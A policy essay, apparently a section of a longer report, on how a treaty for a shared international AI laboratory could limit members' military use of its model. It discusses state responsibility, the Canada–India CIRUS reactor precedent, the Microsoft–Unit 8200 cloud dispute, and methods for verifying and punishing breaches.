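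In a war, a member state can act much faster if it can decide on military use itself than if it needs a vote. An invaded member could start using the model for air defence that night, whereas under a unanimity rule it could rely only on permission obtained in advance. But a member that starts a war has the same freedom, because no other member has to agree that its cause is defensive.

### What the other members give up

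A member can end up paying for military uses it opposes, without being able to opt out as it can from ESA's optional defence programme. Suppose ten members each put €300 million into training a model, and one uses it to select targets. The other nine have paid 90% of the cost of training it. The treaty could require military users to pay extra and direct the money to civilian research. This would compensate the members that object, but they would still have helped fund the military use.

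A member's army might also use the model against another country that paid for it. If two members clashed over a border, one could ask the model to find the other's artillery in satellite images. If the laboratory's treaty gave members unlimited discretion, it would permit this use even if the attack itself broke the UN Charter.

Members may also share the blame for uses they had no part in. Spradling warned of "guilt by association" if the United States ran a military command post in its section of the station. The Europeans could reply that the section was legally American, but he thought this would look weak because the sections were so closely connected. A country that helped to train the model would have an even weaker defense.

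### When help makes a state responsible

A member may also be legally responsible, but only under limited conditions. Under Article 16 of the International Law Commission's 2001 articles, a state shares responsibility for an unlawful act that it knowingly helps another state commit. The International Court of Justice treated this rule as customary law in 2007, so it does not depend on a treaty. The commission's commentary adds that the help must contribute significantly to the act and that the helper must intend to facilitate it. Lawyers disagree about the intent requirement because the article mentions only knowledge.

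Article 14 of the commission's 2011 articles on international organisations applies the same test to an organisation that helps a state. It would normally cover a laboratory founded by treaty, but probably not EFAI's planned laboratory, which would be an ordinary company. Lawyers would have to look instead at the conduct of the governments behind the company.

Suppose a member's army uses the hosted model to rank buildings for attack, then bombs apartment blocks that have no military use. The laboratory's computers produced the ranking, which may well be a significant contribution to the attacks. If its staff did not know what the army was doing, the laboratory would lack the knowledge needed for it to be responsible. But if a UN inquiry then published the dates and locations of the strikes, and the laboratory kept answering similar requests from the army, it would find it much harder to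 deny responsibility.

The UN had a similar problem in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, where its peacekeepers supported the national army. In 2009 its legal counsel advised that the peacekeepers could not lawfully keep supporting an operation if they had reason to believe the army units involved were violating humanitarian law. The commission cites this advice in its commentary on Article 14. An AI treaty should therefore let the laboratory stop serving a user if it has reason to believe the user is violating humanitarian law, even if the treaty otherwise leaves military use to the members.

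The other member governments are less directly involved in the strikes. They paid for a general-purpose model, perhaps years earlier and with no unlawful strike in mind, and belonging to an organisation doesn't by itself make a state responsible for what the organisation does. A government would be more likely to be held responsible if it knew about the strikes and still let its data centre process the army's requests, or voted to give the army more computing time.

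When a member state has its own copy of the model, the laboratory's help mostly ends when it delivers the weights. The laboratory is unlikely to be responsible for strikes that nobody could have foreseen at delivery, but sending an improved version after the inquiry would be new help.

Letting each member state decide on its own military use reduces the other members' exposure in one way, because they don't approve particular uses as they would under unanimity. But they also can't stop a use they learn about unless the treaty gives them a way to do so.

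### Discretion with limits

The treaty can keep the basic choice with each member and still protect the others from the worst results. A clause might read:

> Each member shall decide whether its armed forces and intelligence agencies may use the shared model, its outputs or a derived model, but no member shall use them: (a) to design biological or chemical weapons; (b) to carry out an attack that a human commander has not approved, or to decide on the use of nuclear weapons; or (c) to attack another member, spy on its government or enter its computer networks without consent, except as necessary to repel an armed attack by that member. A member shall notify the council 30 days before a new class of military or intelligence use begins, or within seven days of its start if the member is under armed attack. No member shall give a non-member access for such use unless every other member agrees.

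The list is short because it has to be acceptable to governments that want to use the model in war. Treaties already ban biological and chemical weapons. Britain, France and the United States said in 2022 that they would keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, so paragraph (b) should not be too hard for them to accept. A ban on all nuclear weapons work would probably keep France out.

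The notice should name the user, the class of use and the form of access, without operational details. It gives the other members time to object in public or ask questions, but no veto. Some governments might prefer not to know, given the rules on responsibility, but a notice that an army will use the model for logistics adds little to their legal risk because it contains nothing about a particular unlawful strike.

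Paragraph (c) would matter most to members that distrust each other. Its exception is necessary because a country can hardly be expected to agree to leave its best model switched off while a fellow member invades it. However, both sides in a border clash will claim that the other fired first. Under hosted access, the laboratory could suspend both armies' use of the model until the council decided, though this would favour whichever side depended on it less. The paragraph also doesn't protect a member's allies that don't belong to the laboratory.

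As with a ban, the treaty should require every member's consent to drop a forbidden use or weaken paragraph (c).

### The six test cases

The table covers cases where the user's own government has agreed. It uses the definitions recommended earlier, under which payroll is not a military use.

| Use of the model | Discretion without limits | Discretion with limits |
|---|---|---|
| A defence ministry runs its payroll and translates documents | Allowed, including captured battle plans | Allowed, with notice if the documents serve an operation |
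| A military hospital decides which patients to treat first | Allowed, even if it puts its own soldiers ahead of worse-injured enemies, which the Geneva Conventions forbid | Allowed with notice; the Geneva Conventions still apply |
| A signals-intelligence agency defends a civilian power grid | Allowed, and the agency may keep software flaws for later attacks | Allowed with notice, but it may not use the flaws to enter a fellow member's networks |
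| An intelligence agency analyses intercepted messages | Allowed, even if they come from a fellow member's government | Allowed with notice, except for spying on a fellow member's government |
| An army selects targets in a war of self-defence | Allowed, and the army's government alone judges whether the war is defensive | Allowed with notice if a commander approves each attack; forbidden against a fellow member that did not attack first |
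| Engineers design a weapon | Allowed | Allowed with notice, except for biological and chemical weapons |

The limits matter most for intercepted messages and target selection, where a member is most likely to be harmed by the model it paid for. They do much less for a neutral country that objects to its partners' wars elsewhere. Such a country would be notified when another member's army started using the model to choose targets, and could refuse to run that work in its own data centre, but it could not stop the army from running it in someone else's.

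## Detecting a breach and responding to it

A limit on military use protects the other members only if they can find out about a breach and respond to it. Canada had trouble with both after it gave India CIRUS, a research reactor near Mumbai, for peaceful purposes in the 1950s. India used plutonium from CIRUS in its first nuclear test, in May 1974, and called the explosion peaceful.

### How India kept its reading of "peaceful"

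Canada and India signed the reactor agreement on 28 April 1956. It allowed India to use the reactor only for peaceful purposes, according to the summary in NonPro Archive's *CIRUS Reactor* (1956). The United States supplied heavy water, which the reactor needed to run, and India agreed to use the water for "research into and the use of atomic energy for peaceful purposes". That wording comes from *Indian Nuclear Explosion* (1974), a cable the American diplomat David Schneider sent on the day of India's nuclear test. Neither promise mentioned explosions. Some American scientists had suggested using nuclear explosives to dig canals and harbours, so India could argue that a test was peaceful.

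Canada and India agreed on checks only in February 1960, in a letter they tried to keep secret. A Canadian diplomat showed it to an American official, whose notes survive as the National Security Archive's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1960). India's atomic energy commission would keep the records, inspect itself and count the fuel once a year. Canada could ask for a joint audit, but the two countries would have to write the report together. The audit would cover only plutonium from Canadian fuel, although, according to the letter, nobody could tell it apart from plutonium made with Indian fuel in the same reactor.

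The American replied that he thought Canada had no safeguards at all. The Canadian privately agreed that the terms were bad, but said his country was too committed to the project to get better ones. If Canada had insisted on them, India might have finished the reactor alone, and a failure would have damaged Canada's reputation. The members of an AI laboratory would be in the same position if they handed out national copies of the model before negotiating inspections.

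India's plans were not much of a secret. *US was wary of India's nuclear programme even in 1960s* (Firstpost, 2022) reports that Canadian visitors to the reactor in June 1968 were uneasy about data that pointed towards a nuclear device. In 1970 the US State Department told India that a peaceful explosion was indistinguishable from a weapons test, and that using CIRUS plutonium for a peaceful explosion would break the promise about the heavy water (Wilson Center, 1972). India rejected this reading. Schneider found no "dissimulation" in India's public statements, because its officials had openly said they were studying such explosions. When India carried out the test, the governments had therefore known for about four years that they disagreed about the word "peaceful" and had not settled the question.

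Canada suspended nuclear cooperation at once. It then tried and failed to negotiate stricter safeguards, and formally ended the relationship in May 1976, according to Martin's *Canadian Nuclear Cooperation with India & Pakistan*. The Canadian Coalition for Nuclear Responsibility, a campaign group, calls the suspension a "relatively empty gesture" because India no longer needed Canadian engineers and built four more reactors of Canadian design without them. CIRUS ran until 2010, according to the National Security Archive.

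### The terms Canada demanded afterwards

Canada had more success with its other customers. In 1977, according to NZPA-Reuter's *Canada, Common Market near nuclear accord*, it was still demanding stronger safeguards before it would resume nuclear sales to Western Europe. Its 1994 treaty with Argentina, published as the Government of Canada's *Co-operation in the Peaceful Uses of Nuclear Energy* (1996), removes the ambiguity that India had used. Under Article VII, peaceful purposes do not include developing, making, acquiring or testing "any nuclear explosive devices", whatever a government calls them.

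The same article relies on inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate. If the agency stops inspecting, the two countries must arrange an equivalent system immediately. An AI treaty needs a similar fallback, because its inspectors might lose their funding or a government might refuse to work with them.

An annex to the Argentine treaty covers equipment that the recipient builds with the supplier's technology. After consulting the recipient, the supplier can also bring other equipment of the same type under the treaty if that equipment starts operating within 20 years of the original. A drafter could adapt this rule for derived models. If a member trained a defence model of similar design within, say, two years of receiving the weights, the other members could require that member, which has the training records, to prove that the model was independent.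 Two years may be too long in such a fast-moving field, and a government with a large defence programme would want a shorter period.

### What inspectors can count

The IAEA checks whether a country's declarations are correct and complete. If a store held 100 kilograms of plutonium last year and holds 92 now, the country has to explain the missing 8. This method can miss a diversion. According to Schneider, Canada's nuclear regulator thought in 1972 that India could divert enough material for a first device and pass off the loss as scrap. But inspectors who doubt the figures can at least measure the material again.

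Recounting won't reveal that someone has copied a model's weights, because copying leaves nothing missing. Measurement doesn't help either. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, describe two Soviet missiles that looked identical from outside, although a treaty banned only one. Inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons, but Fujimoto and Benz know of no comparable test that would reveal an AI system's harmful effects in advance.

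Most research on verifying AI agreements concentrates on chips because they are easier to count than weights. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) apply the IAEA's two questions to computing. They would check that declared work is what the operator claims and that nobody is running undeclared work. But they designed their methods for projects that use thousands of advanced chips for months, and they note that small-scale AI may often be enough for narrow military purposes.

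An office of military analysts could probably run a national copy on fewer than 100 chips. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, estimate what an outsider could find at different sizes, measured in Nvidia's H100 chips:

- A site with 10,000 chips draws about 10 megawatts, and satellites can usually find it by its large cooling plant.
- A site with 1,000 chips has cooling equipment like that of a hospital or hotel.
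- A site with 100 chips fits into a 12-metre container and shows nothing distinctive from outside.

They caution that the first estimate rests on a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better. Even if the agencies could find sites ten times smaller, they would still miss the container.

Baker and colleagues describe six verification methods. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, devices that record the data passing between them, and sensors that measure things such as power use. The other three rely on people, through whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence agencies. The technical methods need much more development before a determined government would find them hard to evade. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, likewise expect any system set up soon to depend heavily on whistleblowers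 and interviews. They also think it is difficult to verify a claim about every use of a model, as a ban on military use requires.

A treaty written now should protect people who report breaches. An analyst who tells foreign inspectors that a targeting office is using the model would normally commit a crime under her country's secrecy laws. The treaty should require members to exempt reports to a small, security-cleared inspectorate from those laws. Some governments will refuse, and the others can consider that before agreeing to give them a national copy of the model.

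### Checking use under hosted access

Under hosted access, the laboratory can see who holds each account, how much they use it and when, and can compare this with what the user is supposed to do. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) rates such cross-checks between declared use and a customer's line of business as relatively established and not invasive. They would flag a fisheries institute that suddenly sends 200,000 images a night, but not a defence ministry with an account for translation, because a ministry would be expected to translate documents.

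The members also need to know that the laboratory's records are complete, since its host country might be running secret jobs. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that would take a digital fingerprint of all traffic entering or leaving a data centre. The operator would later have to show that its declared jobs match the fingerprints. The proposal does not cover whether a declared job is permitted.

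To judge that, somebody may have to read the requests, and agencies will resist showing secret ones to foreigners. Baker and colleagues suggest several ways to store sensitive data for verification, including letting users keep their own logs, and estimate that storage would cost roughly 0.01% as much as running the model. The ministry could keep the text of its requests while the laboratory kept only a fingerprint of each one. In an inquiry, the ministry would show selected requests to cleared inspectors, who could use the fingerprints to check that nobody had altered them. The ministry could still claim to have lost the files, so the treaty should make a missing log a breach in itself.

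The inspectors may not be able to tell the purpose of a request even from complete logs. They would then need evidence from outside the model, such as contracts, payments and interviews.

### Microsoft and Unit 8200

The closest real case of a host policing a military customer is a dispute over cloud storage. Unit 8200, Israel's military signals-intelligence unit, stored intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's Azure service, mostly in the Netherlands. By July 2025 the system held the equivalent of about 200 million hours of audio, according to Tech Times' *Microsoft Removes Israel General Manager After Azure Stored 200 Million Hours* (2026). Microsoft (2025) confirmed that its standard terms prohibit storing data from mass surveillance of civilians.

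Microsoft initially said it had no evidence of a breach. It opened a formal review after *The Guardian* and two partner publications reported on the system on 6 August 2025. On 25 September, 50 days after the article, the company's president told staff it had "ceased and disabled" a set of services to the unit (Smith, 2025, *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*). By then Israel had moved the data out of the EU and was planning to transfer it to Amazon's cloud, according to Reporter.gr's *Η Microsoft διέκοψε την πρόσβαση του Ισραήλ σε υπηρεσίες cloud*.

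The reviewers used only Microsoft's business records and never looked at the stored data, because the company considered it private, as The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones* (2026) explains. The records were enough for Microsoft to conclude that the unit had broken its terms, Tech Times reported, but they did not show exactly what the unit had stored or how it had used the data. The review also found that local managers had not been fully open with headquarters about what their defence customers were doing.

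An AI laboratory could avoid some of these problems by freezing the relevant records on the first day of an inquiry and keeping staff from the accused country off the case. It would still struggle to notice a breach without an outside tip, unless it checked its military customers more closely than Microsoft did.

### Checking a national copy

When a member country runs its own copy of the model, the laboratory has no accounts or traffic to examine. Each member could declare every computer that holds the weights, and inspectors could visit those computers and read their logs. But the inspectors would have no practical way to prove that no other copy exists.

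Secure hardware might eventually narrow this gap. Baker and colleagues describe chips that would hold the weights in encrypted form and pass them only to other chips with the same protections. A member could then run its copy but not move it to an ordinary computer. The chips would work even against small-scale use, which most of their other methods would miss. But they would have to withstand attack by a government that has physical possession of them.

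Hardware that enforces rules would also remove part of the reason for having a national copy, because it could let a foreigner switch the model off. Baker and colleagues recommend that several parties approve any enforcement action, which would reassure a ministry only if it trusted at least some of them.

### A research account that serves a targeting office

Suppose a laboratory has ten members and a general ban on military use. One member's mapping institute has a hosted account for measuring flood damage. In March the account's traffic rises from 5,000 photographs a day to 60,000, mostly at night. A week later an employee tells the laboratory that the answers go to an army targeting office.

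The laboratory first asks for an explanation, the mildest step Baker and colleagues suggest for unclear evidence. The government replies that the institute is mapping war damage for aid agencies, which is plausible because both jobs use the same photographs. The laboratory suspends the account for 30 days, freezes its records and appoints three cleared inspectors from other members.

The inspectors pick 500 fingerprints at random and ask the institute for the matching requests. If one request in 100 reveals a military purpose, the sample has about a 99% chance of including at least one such request. If only one in 1,000 does, the chance falls to about 39%. In this case, the sample contains only requests to identify buildings and vehicles. The inspectors find their proof at the institute's offices, in a contract with the defence ministry that requires the institute to send the results to the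 targeting office every morning.

Once a breach is reported, the council votes without the accused member. Six of the other nine governments have to agree, so the accused would need four allies to block the finding. If the council finds a breach, it closes the account and suspends the member's other access for six months, except for hospitals and emergency services. The breach would be failing to get approval under a unanimity rule, or failing to notify the council under national discretion with limits.

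Suppose instead that the institute has a national copy. The laboratory never sees the jump in traffic, so its only evidence is the employee's report. The government has declared three computers, and the inspectors find flood maps on all of them. The employee may be mistaken, someone may have rewritten the logs, or the targeting office may be using a fourth computer. The inspectors ask to visit the office, but the government refuses because the office is a military site.

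Without further evidence, the council can't fairly find that the office used the model. But if the treaty makes it a breach to refuse an inspection, the council can find the government in breach for that. Baker and colleagues point out that nuclear inspectors can treat a refusal as a sign of a violation. A government that hasn't misused the model may also refuse, to protect unrelated secrets, so the treaty should let it offer an alternative, such as a visit by inspectors from a country it trusts. Even if the council is sure of the breach, it can't switch off the member's copy. It can order the member to delete the weights, but can't confirm that the member has done so.

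### From consultation to expulsion

ITER's parties chose the mildest responses to a breach. Under Article 25 of the *Agreement on the Establishment of the ITER International Fusion Energy Organization*, they first discuss a dispute among themselves. If that fails, either side can ask the council's chair to mediate, or another member's representative if the chair's own government is involved. The mediator must hold a meeting within 30 days, finish within another 60 and recommend a solution. Neither side has to follow the recommendation, and the dispute goes to arbitration only if both sides agree. The agreement does not let the council suspend or expel a member.

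This procedure suits a dispute about a late magnet delivery, but it is too weak to deal with secret military use. An army could use the model for the whole 90 days, and its government could then refuse arbitration. Under the Canada–Argentina treaty, either country can demand binding arbitration. If one fails to appoint an arbitrator within 30 days, the other can ask the president of the International Court of Justice to appoint one.

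CERN's convention lets two-thirds of all its members expel a state that fails to meet its essential obligations. That power would not help here, because CERN's military ban does not bind the members. If a treaty has no rule of its own, Article 60 of the Vienna Convention generally requires all the other parties to agree before they suspend the treaty towards a state in serious breach, so a single ally of that state could block the suspension.

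The table shows how much each response depends on the form of access.

| Response | Under hosted access | With a national copy |
|---|---|---|
| Consultation and mediation | The laboratory's records give both sides facts to discuss | The accused member holds nearly all the evidence |
| Suspended access | Stops the use immediately | Stops only updates and technical help |
| Lost votes | Reduces the member's influence | Reduces the member's influence |
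| Expulsion | Ends the member's access | Leaves the member with the weights and may end inspections |
| Binding arbitration | Slow, but the suspension can continue meanwhile | Slow, and the use can continue meanwhile |

If a neutral member lost its vote over a minor breach, the others could then approve military uses it had always blocked. A suspended member should therefore keep its vote on amendments and on the definition of "peaceful".

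Expulsion also ends a government's reasons to cooperate, so its duties have to outlast its membership. Under ITER's Article 26, a party that withdraws keeps any continuing obligation that arose before it left. This probably means that it must still use ITER's technology only for peaceful purposes. The Canada–Argentina treaty is clearer because it lists the articles that survive termination, including those on peaceful use, inspection and arbitration. An AI treaty could combine these rules:

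> If the laboratory has reasonable grounds to suspect a forbidden use, it may suspend the account concerned for up to 30 days. The member shall answer the laboratory's questions within 14 days and give cleared inspectors access to any computer that they reasonably believe holds the weights. Refusing access, or failing to produce a required log, is a breach. Two-thirds of the other members may find a breach and suspend the member's access, updates or votes, except its vote on amendments. The member may challenge the decision before a tribunal, whose ruling is binding. This treaty's duties on use, inspection and arbitration continue after expulsion, withdrawal or the end of the treaty.

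### Does suspension deter a member that holds the weights?

Suppose hosted access to the model is worth €100 million a year to a member, and a secret military use would bring it another €10 million. If the others have a one-in-four chance of discovering the use and would then suspend the member for a year, its expected loss is €25 million, more than it would gain by cheating. A suspended member with a national copy would lose only the improvements in the next version, worth perhaps €20 million, so its expected loss would be €5 million, half of what it would gain.

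Each member could pay a deposit that it forfeits if it breaks the rules. In this example, a deposit of more than €20 million would make cheating unprofitable again. But a breach is also harder to discover when a member has its own copy of the model. If the chance of discovery fell to one in twenty, the deposit would have to exceed €180 million. No realistic deposit would deter a government that thought the model could save it from losing a war.

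India's experience is mixed evidence on this point. Canada's suspension could not recover the plutonium, and India kept the reactor and the knowledge of how to build more. But Canada led the effort to isolate India's nuclear industry, according to Business Standard, and the two countries did not sign a new cooperation agreement until 2010. India did not test again until 1998, though fear of further isolation was at most one of its reasons for waiting. The new agreement also had stricter terms, under which Canadian supplies go only to sites that the IAEA inspects, according to the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission.

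Suspension works better if the user can't go to another supplier. Canada saw this in 1977, when it proposed binding rules requiring all nuclear suppliers to suspend cooperation in serious cases (NonPro Archive, *Pages 27-30 from FCO 66912*, 2023). The members of an AI laboratory could promise not to give a suspended member access through their own national copies, but they could not stop an American or Chinese company from selling that member a different model.

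They could also keep the newest model hosted and give out national copies of only an older version. In the example above, if the older copy were worth €50 million a year, a suspended member would lose the other €50 million. With a one-in-four chance of discovery, its expected loss would be €12.5 million, again more than it could gain by cheating. A defence ministry might reply that an old copy is hardly better than the open models its army can already download.
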